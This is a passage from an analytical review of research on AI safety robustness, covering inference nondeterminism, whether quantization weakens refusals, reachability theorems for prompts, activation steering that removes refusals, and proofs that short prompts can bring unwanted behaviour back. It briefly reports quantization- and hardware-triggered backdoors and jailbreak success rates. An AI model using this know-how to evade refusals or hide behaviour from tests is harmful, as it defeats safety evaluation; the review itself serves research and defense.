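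*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different completions. Rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch made all 1,000 identical, but it also made the model somewhat slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode, now available in SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

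A tiny rounding error can change which token a model picks when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, everything after it can differ too, and longer answers are more likely to contain such a change. If one token in 1,000 flipped, about 10% of 100-token answers would change, and practically all 10,000-token answers would.

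Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, both kinds of variation disappeared. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers have a large effect on accuracy. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1 percentage point.

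Refusals seem to be more stable than the exact text. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that at temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its text exactly for only 17.6% of prompts. But in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) estimates that changing the batch changed the model's actual behaviour in about 0.16% of cases, based on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automatic scoring had suggested a higher rate, but manual review found that only 17 of 63 apparent changes were real. In a wider test of 15 models, changes from compliance to refusal were about twice as common as the reverse. Rounding seems to be the cause. Of 55 answers whose labels had changed before, 22 changed again on a standard server, and none did with calculations that don't depend on the batch.

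The choice of software can matter more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights at temperature zero in several popular programs, and the jailbreak vulnerability of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B varied by 8.9 percentage points. In their mathematics tests, the largest gaps came partly from hidden settings, so rounding may not be the main reason that results differ. One program, for example, added an extra token to the prompt and penalized repetition by default.

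### Does quantization weaken refusals?

Quantization changes the numbers far more than adding them in a different order does. Besides Kaya's tests on small chat models, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured refusals of harmful medical requests, and *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested models with only the KV cache quantized. The table shows some of their results.

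| Model | Quantized part | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weights, 4 bits | Complied with jailbreak prompts | 45.0% | 34.8% | Kaya |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Weights, 4 bits | Continued a harmful answer after a forced start | 18.0% | 24.2% | Kaya |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Weights, 4 bits | Refused harmful medical requests | 37.3% | 30.7% | *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* |
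| Gemma-2-9B | KV cache, 4 bits | Refused harmful requests | 72.8% | 73.1% | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* |
| Gemma-2-9B | KV cache, 2 bits | Refused harmful requests | 72.8% | 13.4% | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KV cache, 2 bits | Refused harmful requests | 65.3% | 34.7% | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* |

Quantizing a model to 2 bits does obvious damage, but quantizing to 4 bits doesn't consistently make it safer or less safe. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks, though it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. In the forced-start test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and checked whether the model continued it. When people labeled the answers, Qwen2.5-3B's increase in compliance was 19 points instead of 6, with a wide margin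 of error. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Random errors as large as the rounding errors moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the effect, and halving them roughly halved it. So the effect depends on which way the individual weights round. This explains why the number of bits doesn't reliably predict the effect. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not significantly change Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B.

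Ordinary quality checks are also a poor guide to a quantized model's safety. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points with little or no loss of text quality. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods for making 4-bit copies. Formats with at least 5 bits never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, according to an AI judge.

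In Kadadekar's tests, both AWQ and GPTQ lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by over 20 points, but Kaya's main 4-bit copy of the same model became more cautious. The tests also used different prompts, so the quantization method may not fully explain the difference. A general claim that 4-bit models are less safe, or that they are just as safe, would be wrong.

### What does a test of one version say about another?

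A developer often tests the 16-bit version of a model, and someone else runs a 4-bit copy on different hardware. The two versions compute different functions, so a proof or a perfect test result for one doesn't automatically hold for the other.

The test is still evidence, because small changes to the scores rarely change which token is on top. If at every step the top token leads by more than twice the largest change in any score, the text stays the same. Rounding will therefore usually preserve a firm refusal but may break a borderline one. Kaya cites a study by Razan and Shivam in which the refusals that broke under 4-bit rounding were the weakest ones in the original model. Attackers look for prompts that produce these borderline refusals.

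Average-case claims carry over better than worst-case claims. If two versions of a model get different labels on 1% of the test prompts, their refusal rates on those prompts can differ by at most 1 percentage point. The difference is often smaller, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Kaya's 8-bit copies got different labels on 3% to 10% of prompts, but their overall rates barely changed. But a claim that the model refuses every prompt in the test becomes false if even one label changes.

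None of this reasoning protects against sabotage. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision but badly once a user quantizes them. Pape and colleagues cite similar attacks, in which a hidden behaviour appears only on certain hardware. A test of the original version would miss both. The practical answer is to repeat the safety tests on the exact version and software that people will use.

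### How small errors grow over a long task

Rounding is only one way a trained network deviates from an ideal one. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) describes what happens when small deviations of any kind add up over a long task. It treats the real model as a copy of an ideal transformer that always gets the task right, but with slightly wrong weights. At each step, the wrong weights shift attention a little towards irrelevant tokens. The model writes a wrong token once the total error in its final list exceeds some threshold τ.

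They assume that the error can point in q different directions, one for each plausible kind of mistake, and that its size in each direction follows a normal distribution. For a task of length c, the variance is σ²c². If the errors at different tokens were independent, the variance would grow only in proportion to c, but the tokens in these tasks are so alike that their errors tend to point the same way. The chance of getting the whole task right is then

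$$a=\frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac q2,\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac q2\right)},\qquad r=\frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

where γ is the incomplete gamma function and Γ is the ordinary one. For q = 2, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this formula, with r = 0.0001, with a model that has the same small chance of a mistake at every step. The two agree at length 100.

| Length of task | Accumulating errors | Independent mistakes |
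|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

If errors accumulate, a developer who tested only tasks of length 10 would see a perfect record and have no warning that performance collapses at length 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including multiplication, reversing a list and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since overtaken. The formula, with q and r fitted for each model and task, matched the measured accuracy well in nearly every case, and better than a formula that assumes independent mistakes. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula worked again.

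A good fit doesn't prove the explanation is correct. The version in which the variance grows in proportion to c fits about equally well if q is larger, so the data don't show how the errors combine. None of the tasks involves safety, and each has a single right answer that a short program could compute.

However, one prediction about attention did hold up. If errors come from attending to the wrong tokens, labelling the tokens should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labelled each digit with its place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

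Their model also suggests that writing out intermediate steps limits the growth of errors. When a language model picks a token, any error too small to change the choice disappears, because the next step starts from the exact embedding of that token. Latent reasoning has no such correction, so small errors could carry over from one step to the next.

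## Is there an input for every output?

If every possible output of a trained model had some input that produces it, safety training could make harmful outputs harder to find but could never rule them out. Mathematicians call a function surjective if every point in its output space has at least one input that produces it. Some theorems imply that transformers are surjective, while others imply that most outputs have no input. These results are compatible because they rely on different definitions of an input.

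If the program draws tokens at random, the answer is trivially yes. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any prompt can lead to any text. The probability may be very small, as with a text of 100 tokens that each have a probability of one in a million, which would appear with probability 10^−600. Most of the theorems therefore concern either the lists of numbers inside the network or greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token.

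### If users could choose the embeddings

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that transformers with pre-layer normalization are surjective. In this design, which most current models use in some form, each part of a layer rescales a copy of its input, processes the copy and adds the result to the original. It computes

$$g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

where LN is the normalization and f is either attention or the position-wise part. The proof that some x gives any chosen target y is short:

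1. A normalized list cannot be longer than some fixed length, however large x is. A continuous function stays bounded on such a region, so the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M.
2. Define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is at most ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself.
3. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is. Call this point x*.
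4. Then x* = y − f(LN(x*)), which rearranges to g(x*) = y.

In one dimension, for example, the function x + 5 sin x takes every real value. The sine term shifts x by at most 5, so the function still runs continuously from very negative to very positive values.

Brouwer's theorem requires F to be continuous. Textbook normalization is not continuous when all the numbers in a list are equal, but software makes it continuous by adding a small constant to the divisor.

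The same proof works for all positions of a text at once, and a chain of surjective functions is itself surjective. So for any sequence of final lists, some sequence of input lists produces it. The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so safety training can't change the conclusion.

This result is less alarming than it sounds because it comes mostly from the step that adds the original input back. Jiang and Haghtalab show that neither softmax attention nor a standard position-wise part is almost always surjective by itself, and note that the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective. Their bounds imply that the whole network moves any list by at most a fixed distance C, so the input that produces a target lies within C of that target. If the target is much farther than C from zero, the input is nearly a copy of it.

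They therefore compare the risk for language models to asking a model to repeat a text, which requires the attacker to know the text already. They worry more about robots, because an attacker may know exactly which path would make a drone hit something. They prove that, for a common type of robot controller, almost any sequence of actions has a sequence of observations that causes it. But this theorem also allows observations of any value, whereas a camera's pixel values fall within a fixed range.

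Jiang and Haghtalab tested the idea on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from newspaper articles published in 2025, long after the model was trained, and 25 strings of random words. For all 45, they found input lists that made the model's top tokens at each position spell out the target. A model's ability to output a text under unusual inputs therefore doesn't prove that the text was in its training data, which matters in copyright disputes.

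### Why the theorem doesn't cover typed prompts

Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorem needs direct control over the embeddings and doesn't apply directly to attacks that use text prompts. Its conclusion is false for typed text. A context window allows only finitely many prompts, while the possible final lists fill a continuous space, so almost every list has no prompt that produces it.

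They also prove that choosing the embeddings freely isn't enough once the model generates more than one step. If the network's first output is used directly as its next input, the second output must lie within C of the first, so most pairs of outputs are impossible. A language model instead feeds back the embedding of the token it picked, but by the same reasoning its next list must lie within C of one of finitely many embeddings. This doesn't rule out any particular text, because a token only has to have the highest score for the program to pick it.

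People who can set the embeddings freely usually also have the model's weights, so they can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. Surjectivity adds little to what they can already do. It is more relevant to products that accept images or sound, which give users finer, though still incomplete, control over the numbers that enter the network.

Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that safety training is not enough on its own and that filters have a role too. That is sensible advice, but for a text-only service, the jailbreaks people have found are much better evidence for it than this theorem.

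### Steered states that match no prompt

Restricting the input to text can reverse the answer. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies activation steering, in which someone with access to a model adds a fixed list of numbers, the vector v, to its activations while it runs. Researchers usually compute v by averaging the activations over prompts that have some property, such as requests the model refuses, and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Subtracting a refusal vector from the activations can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

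People often cite such demonstrations as evidence that a model's safety training is brittle. Mishra and colleagues prove that almost surely no text prompt can put the model into the same internal state.

A model has only finitely many prompts, so its natural states are scattered points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Intuitively, a state shifted by v would land on another natural state only by coincidence. To make this precise, the proof applies the argument for injectivity to the distance between a steered state and the natural state of another prompt, and uses a hand-constructed setting of the weights for which this distance isn't zero.

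They prove this first for random steering vectors and then for vectors computed in the usual way, from averages. The second proof assumes there is no position at which all the prompts in one of the two sets have the same token. Taken literally, this assumption is false for most chat models, because their prompts all start with the same marker. A slightly different proof could probably do without it. Someone could also choose v so that the steered state matches another prompt's state at one position, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the states almost surely differ at the next token.

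As with injectivity, "almost surely" refers to exact arithmetic. The theorem doesn't cover quantized models, but a 4-bit model gave similar results in the paper's experiments.

They tested three open models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using a refusal vector and a vector that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. The method that recovers a prompt from a model's hidden states worked on every prompt without steering, but always failed at the first token with steering. When they took the closest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model gave its unsteered answer to it. The search covered only prompts of the same length as the original, so it couldn't rule out a match with a longer prompt.

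### The same behaviour from a different state

Mishra and colleagues are right that successful steering doesn't prove that a text jailbreak exists. But in a figure caption they make the stronger claim that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The theorem doesn't support this claim, because it is about internal states, and many different states lead to the same text.

The theorem holds for steering vectors of any length above zero. If we make a steering vector a billion times shorter, so that it no longer affects which token the model picks, the steered state still matches no prompt in exact arithmetic. But the original prompt produces exactly the same text without steering.

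More generally, a token has the highest score throughout a region of the space of final lists. At each step, a prompt only has to put the final list somewhere in the right region, not at one particular point.

In the paper's own experiments, for example, some text prompts got Llama-3.2-1B to answer requests it normally refuses, even though these prompts moved its internal states farther from the steered ones. The paper also uses 572 harmful requests to compare steering with a simple attack that changes only the text. The table shows how often two versions of Llama 3 8B complied, according to a crude test that looks for certain phrases in the response. The second version had extra training to withstand disturbances to its internal states.

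| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Same model with extra training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

Steering was a good guide to what text could do in the ordinary model but not in the second model, at least for this one attack. Developers therefore have to measure the effects of steering and text separately, as Mishra and colleagues recommend.

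To protect users, a theorem would have to show that no prompt produces a state close enough to a harmful one to yield the same tokens. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

Their result is compatible with surjectivity because a model's state can have an input made of arbitrary numbers even when no input made of words produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem also applies to the layers below the point where the steering vector enters, so the steered states do have such a numerical input.

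### How many texts can prompts reach?

Texts are easier to count than internal states because, under greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one continuation. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* to put an upper bound on the number of texts a model can produce. Their argument is similar to their earlier one about how much a model can learn from a prompt.

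They consider soft prompts of m vectors, each a list of d numbers. All prompts lie in a ball of radius r, and the network can't tell apart two prompts that are closer than ε, because its precision is finite. Draw a small ball of radius ε/2 around each prompt that the network can distinguish from the others. These balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius r + ε/2. Dividing the volumes gives the maximum number of distinguishable prompts, and so of different outputs:

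$$\left(\frac{r+\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2}\right)^{dm}=\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n texts of n tokens. Some of these must be out of reach as soon as

$$n>\frac{d\,\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}\,m$$

Beyond this length, the reachable share shrinks by a factor of V with each extra token.

The limit is high. If d is 4,096, V is 100,000 and 1 + 2r/ε is 256 (8 bits per number), a single soft prompt vector could in principle select among all texts of up to about 1,970 tokens.

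For typed prompts, we can get a tighter limit by simple counting. There are V^m prompts of m tokens, and each produces one continuation, so they reach at most V^m of the V^n texts of length n, a share of

$$V^{\,m-n}$$

With V = 100,000, prompts of 10 tokens can reach at most one in 10^50 of all texts of 20 tokens.

Random sampling makes little difference. Meyer and colleagues note that if greedy decoding can't produce a text from any prompt, then no prompt gives that text a probability above 50%. Otherwise, each of its tokens would also have a probability above 50% given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding would pick them all. A similar count works for lower probabilities. The probabilities of all texts of length n add up to 1, so for each prompt, at most 100 texts can have a probability of 1% or more. The share of texts that some prompt produces with at least 1% probability is therefore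 at most 100 × V^(m−n).

### Why a tiny reachable share gives no safety

Nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish, so a model could produce every text that anyone would want to read even if almost all sequences were unreachable. We therefore can't conclude that harmful texts are probably among the unreachable ones.

Suppose that about 100 tokens could sensibly come next at each point in an English text. There would then be 100^20 = 10^40 sensible texts of 20 tokens, including the harmful ones. Prompts of 10 tokens can reach up to 10^50 texts, which is more than enough to cover them all. Pretraining also pushes a model towards this small set of sensible texts.

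Attackers have other advantages that the count doesn't include. They rarely need one exact text, since any of thousands of paraphrases of the same instructions would work. They can also write a prompt longer than the answer they want, and the limit disappears when m is at least n.

Experiments by Meyer and colleagues confirm that predictable texts are easier to reach. They searched for soft prompts of one to five vectors that would make open models with up to 3 billion parameters output an exact target text. For each prompt length, the search almost always succeeded up to a certain target length, beyond which the success rate dropped sharply. The target length at which half the searches failed grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, as the theory predicts. Passages from old books could be longer than random strings and still be reached, probably because the model can fill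 in much of an ordinary passage on its own.

The basic formula allowed texts 8 to 20 times as long as those the search reached. A refined version, which accounts for some tokens being easier to produce than others, reduced this ratio to between 4.6 and 10.8. That is close for a bound that uses so little information about the network. The search can also miss a prompt that exists, so the true gap may be smaller.

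Meyer and colleagues also derive a limit for prompts of any length, which requires assuming that the network can distinguish only finitely many inputs in total. With the same example numbers as before, this limit begins to exclude texts only at lengths above 10^9,800 tokens. They connect it with an experiment in which models trained to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens failed abruptly on longer ones. I doubt that the limit explains this failure, since the strings still fit into the models' context windows. It seems more likely that the models had not learned a general rule for copying.

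### Searching for short prompts

Counting shows how many texts are reachable, but not which ones. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tried to measure which texts are reachable using ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system such as an aircraft on autopilot.

In their setting, a fixed text x₀ is already in the context, and a user may put a prompt of at most k tokens in front of it. The reachable set R^k(x₀) contains every output that some such prompt produces under greedy decoding. Since nobody can list this set, they define a statistical measure. Given a dataset of pairs of a text x₀ and a desired output y, a model is k-ε controllable if

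$$\Pr\big[\,y\notin R^k(x_0)\,\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the share of cases that fail, not a measure of numerical precision. For example, if prompts of at most 10 tokens can produce the desired output in 97% of cases, the model is k-ε controllable on that dataset with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what k prompt tokens can do to a single attention layer. Let Y be the layer's output at position i of the fixed text when there is no prompt, and let g be the sum of the exponentials of the attention scores at that position. With a prompt, the output becomes

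$$\frac{g\,Y+\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{s_j}v_j}{g+\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{s_j}}$$

where s_j and v_j are the score and the value of the j-th prompt token. To produce a desired output Y*, the prompt has to cancel the part of Y that is perpendicular to Y*. If every score is at most α and every value has length at most B, the prompt can contribute at most k e^α B towards this. The desired output is therefore unreachable if

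$$\|Y_\perp\|>\frac{k\,e^{\alpha}B}{g}$$

The limit grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts can have a larger effect. A longer fixed text tends to increase g, which makes the text harder to override.

This bound is consistent with Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem because the two rest on different assumptions. The theorem lets the user choose every list in the input, with no cap on size, and applies to a network that adds the input back to the output. The bound applies when the user chooses only k lists of limited size, the rest of the text is fixed, and the layer doesn't add its input back to its output. It covers only one attention layer, so we can't use it to certify that a deployed system will never produce a given text.

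Bhargava and colleagues ran their measurements on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are now several generations old. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of at most 10 tokens that made a chosen token the most probable next one.

- When the target was the token that really came next in the article, they succeeded in more than 97% of 5,000 cases with every model.
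- When the targets were the 75 tokens that the model itself considered most probable, they succeeded in at least 85% of cases.
- When they drew the target evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens, from the most to the least probable, they succeeded in 46% of cases with Falcon-7b.

The failures don't prove that these tokens are unreachable, because the search may have missed a prompt that works. A counting argument doesn't prove it either, because a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10^48 prompts of 10 tokens, far more than the number of tokens to reach.

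The most useful finding for safety is that, among the targets the search reached, tokens the model ranked very low didn't necessarily need longer prompts. Sometimes four tokens or fewer made one of the least probable tokens the most probable. So an output's tiny probability in ordinary tests is weak evidence that no prompt can produce it. A separate set of theorems covers how fast prompts can raise the probability of an unwanted behaviour.

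These tests covered only one output token at a time. A harmful answer can be hundreds of tokens long, and controlling one token doesn't guarantee control of the whole answer. The study also didn't test models like today's assistants, which have far more safety training and usually a system prompt and filters.

### Sampling ordinary requests

An operator may care more about whether ordinary requests give reliable control. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit from Apple for measuring this. The toolkit needs no access to a model's weights and works for any system with a limited range of outcomes.

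The tester first decides what to measure, such as how formal a text is, and divides the possible results into N categories. The tester also chooses a distribution of prompts, draws m of them at random, and records which categories the responses fall into. Cheng and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample includes every category that has a probability of at least p, provided that

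$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

If a category has probability at least p, the chance that m independent draws all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such categories, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)^m, and the formula makes m large enough to keep this below δ. With 100 categories and p = δ = 0.05, 149 draws are enough.

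The result can depend on what came earlier in the conversation, so the tester repeats the procedure for several randomly chosen openings and keeps only the categories that were reachable from all of them. A second theorem gives the number of openings needed. The tester needs 57 openings to find categories reachable from at least 90% of openings, with both error settings at 0.05.

Cheng and colleagues then gave models tasks that sound easy. In one, three small language models had to write a text with a given formality between 0 and 1, as scored by another model. After each attempt, the user said how formal the text had been and asked again, for up to five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the whole range of formality from at least 90% of openings. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. The feedback often made the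 models overshoot the target.

Success at one task didn't predict success at another. Qwen3-4B followed requests for formality best. But when asked for sentences with a given average word length, Qwen3-4B covered only 7% of the range, compared with 61% for Gemma3-4B, and often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". Gemma3-4B didn't reach full control when asked for an even or an odd number.

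Image generators had similar trouble. When asked for a specific number of objects from 0 to 20, the best had a median error of about 3.5. Two could produce every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced was almost unrelated to the level requested. An output can therefore be reachable even if the user can't get it by asking for it.

Within the Qwen3 family, control improved as models grew from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. But without examples, even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, not much better than the 0.33 expected from random guessing. Today's leading models are far larger, so they may well do these particular tasks easily. The broader conclusion, that control is fragile and has to be tested for each task, fits what other researchers have found about rules in long conversations.

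### Why sampling doesn't cover an attacker

A tester might use the same theorem to try to certify that a model is safe. Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into two categories, safe and unsafe, to keep the number of samples manageable. With N = 2, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the tester needs 3,688 samples. If none of them is unsafe, the tester can be 95% confident that unsafe responses have a probability below 0.1%.

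But this is an average-case guarantee, and Cheng and colleagues warn that it does not transfer to a different distribution of prompts. An attacker looks for the rare prompt that works rather than drawing prompts at random.

Choosing a broader distribution doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the tester samples uniformly from all 10-token prompts, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each prompt has a probability of 10^−50, so the tester would need more than 10^50 samples to be confident of including a particular one. Sampling prompts from an automated attack program would be more informative, but the guarantee would then cover only attacks from that program.

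For the same reason, the fragile control that Cheng and colleagues found does not protect a model from misuse by someone who searches for prompts that work. The users in that study made ordinary requests from fixed templates, whereas Bhargava and colleagues searched for the best prompt in each case and found that short prompts could often force a chosen token.

The table compares the theorems by the inputs they allow. V is the size of the vocabulary, m the length of the prompt and n the length of the output.

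| Theorem | Permitted input | Conclusion | What it says about a text-only service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surjectivity (Jiang and Haghtalab) | Any numbers at every position | Every sequence of final lists has an input | Nothing directly, since users can't choose the numbers |
| Steering (Mishra and colleagues) | Text prompts | Steered states almost surely match no prompt exactly | Steering doesn't prove that a text jailbreak exists, and the theorem doesn't rule one out |
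| Number of outputs (Meyer and colleagues) | m vectors of limited size, at finite precision | At most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs | True, but weaker than counting text prompts |
| Counting text prompts | m tokens, with greedy decoding | At most a share V^(m−n) of texts is reachable | True, but the reachable texts may include all the harmful ones |
| Attention bound (Bhargava and colleagues) | k vectors of limited size before a fixed text | Some outputs of one attention layer are unreachable | Nothing directly, since a model has many layers and other parts |
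| Sampling bound (Cheng and colleagues) | Random prompts from a chosen distribution | The sample probably includes every outcome with probability of at least p | Applies to similar requests, but not to an attacker's search |

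## Does an unwanted behaviour with any probability left always return?

Softmax gives every text some probability, and safety training usually makes a harmful text less probable without making it impossible. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) use a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds to prove that, under certain assumptions, a short prompt can bring an unwanted behaviour back. They conclude that prompts can reverse "any realistic alignment process" in a model with fixed weights. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which depends on a strong assumption about how a model's behaviour in one sentence relates to its behaviour in the next.

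### A model as a mixture

The framework gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it writes. The theorem therefore covers only the first sentence of a response.

Wolf and colleagues then write the probability that the model gives to a whole text as a weighted sum of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

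$$P(\text{text})=\alpha\,P_-(\text{text})+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(\text{text})$$

This is like tossing a weighted coin once and then letting either the bad part or the good part write the entire text. Three numbers describe the mixture:

- α is the weight of the bad part before the model has read any prompt.
- β measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. On text that the bad part writes, the KL divergence between the two parts' predictions for the next sentence must exceed β on average. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, here as the average of log(P₋/P₊). If β is 10, a typical sentence from the bad part is at least e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable under the bad part as under the good part.
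- γ is a negative number that limits how well the bad part can behave. Its average score must be at most γ after every prompt.

### How a prompt shifts the weights

If we read a text that came from one of two writers, Bayes' rule tells us how likely each writer is. A mixture's predictions change in the same way. After a prompt s, the odds between the two parts are

$$\frac{\text{weight of bad part}}{\text{weight of good part}}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

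A typical sentence from the bad part multiplies these odds by at least e^β. Suppose β is 10 and log 1/α is 20, so the bad part starts with a weight of about two in a billion. One sentence raises the weight to 0.0045%, two to 50%, and three to 99.995%.

The main theorem makes this precise. For any ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

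$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log 4\right)$$

The proof has three steps:

1. If the bad part writes k sentences, log(P₋/P₊) for the whole text exceeds βk on average. At least one text must reach the average, and this text becomes the prompt.
2. After a prompt s, the model's average score differs from the bad part's by at most 2(1 − α)/α times P₊(s)/P₋(s).
3. At the stated length, P₊(s)/P₋(s) is at most αε/4, so the difference is less than ε.

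With log 1/α = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.4 sentences.

The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If safety training made the behaviour another million times rarer, log 1/α would rise by 13.8, and the prompt would need only 1.4 more sentences. This is a good explanation of why a prompt of a few sentences can still produce a behaviour that never appears in ordinary tests. It also fits the finding of Bhargava and colleagues that very short prompts sometimes make a model's least probable tokens its most probable ones.

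Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to three common safeguards:

- A system prompt counts as evidence for the good part, so the user needs extra text in proportion to the system prompt's length.
- In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also count as evidence for the good part, so the user needs more text in total than in a single prompt.
- If a service generates n responses and shows only the best one, the user needs (log n)/β more sentences, which is 0.7 for n = 1,000 and β = 10.

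I don't think the proof of the last extension works. It treats the best of n responses from the bad part as if it were an ordinary one. But if the bad part behaves well in one response out of ten, a batch of 100 will almost certainly contain a good response, and the service will show that one. The result holds only if the bad part practically never behaves well.

### Three sentences to misalign Llama 2

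Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a fairly small open model from 2023. Nobody knows how to extract a bad part from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to make disagreeable statements and used it as a stand-in for the bad part. The copy wrote ten prompts. After each sentence of each prompt, they collected 32 responses from the original chat model and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each response was still well behaved.

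The chat model began to misbehave after about three sentences. This matched an estimate of log(1/α)/β based on how fast the chat model's predictions approached the copy's. A default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. In a separate measurement, β was about 20.

The badly behaved copy is a separate model, not a component of the one tested. The experiment therefore shows that text from a badly behaved model can misalign a well-behaved one, but not that the well-behaved model is a mixture.

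Another problem, mentioned only in an appendix, is that the two measurements used different copies, whose training data differed in how the statements were separated. The estimate of β = 20 comes from a copy whose prompts left the chat model well behaved, which is why Wolf and colleagues could use the chat model as the good part. The prompts that misaligned the chat model came from the other copy. If the first copy had been a component of the chat model with a weight in the range they estimate, its prompts should also have misaligned the chat model within a few sentences.

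They also estimated β for Llama 2 13B before chat training and found it was about five times lower. They conjecture that safety training lowers α, which lengthens the prompt guaranteed to produce the behaviour, but also raises β, which shortens it. Suppose that training raises log 1/α from 4 to 20 and β from 2 to 10. The behaviour becomes almost nine million times rarer, but the guaranteed prompt shrinks from 3.8 sentences to 2.4. The experiment itself gives a more favourable picture of chat training, because the model without it misbehaved after just one sentence and the chat model did not.

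### Why a positive probability is not enough

An unwanted behaviour with some probability left does not always return. For example, a model could make each sentence rude with a probability of 1%, whatever came before. No prompt could then raise the probability of a rude sentence above 1%.

This example doesn't refute the theorem, because the model is not a mixture of the required kind. A mixture gives every text at least α times the probability that the bad part gives it. A part that is always rude writes 100 rude sentences in a row with probability 1, but this model does so with probability 10^−200. As the text gets longer, the ratio of the model's probability to the bad part's falls below any fixed α.

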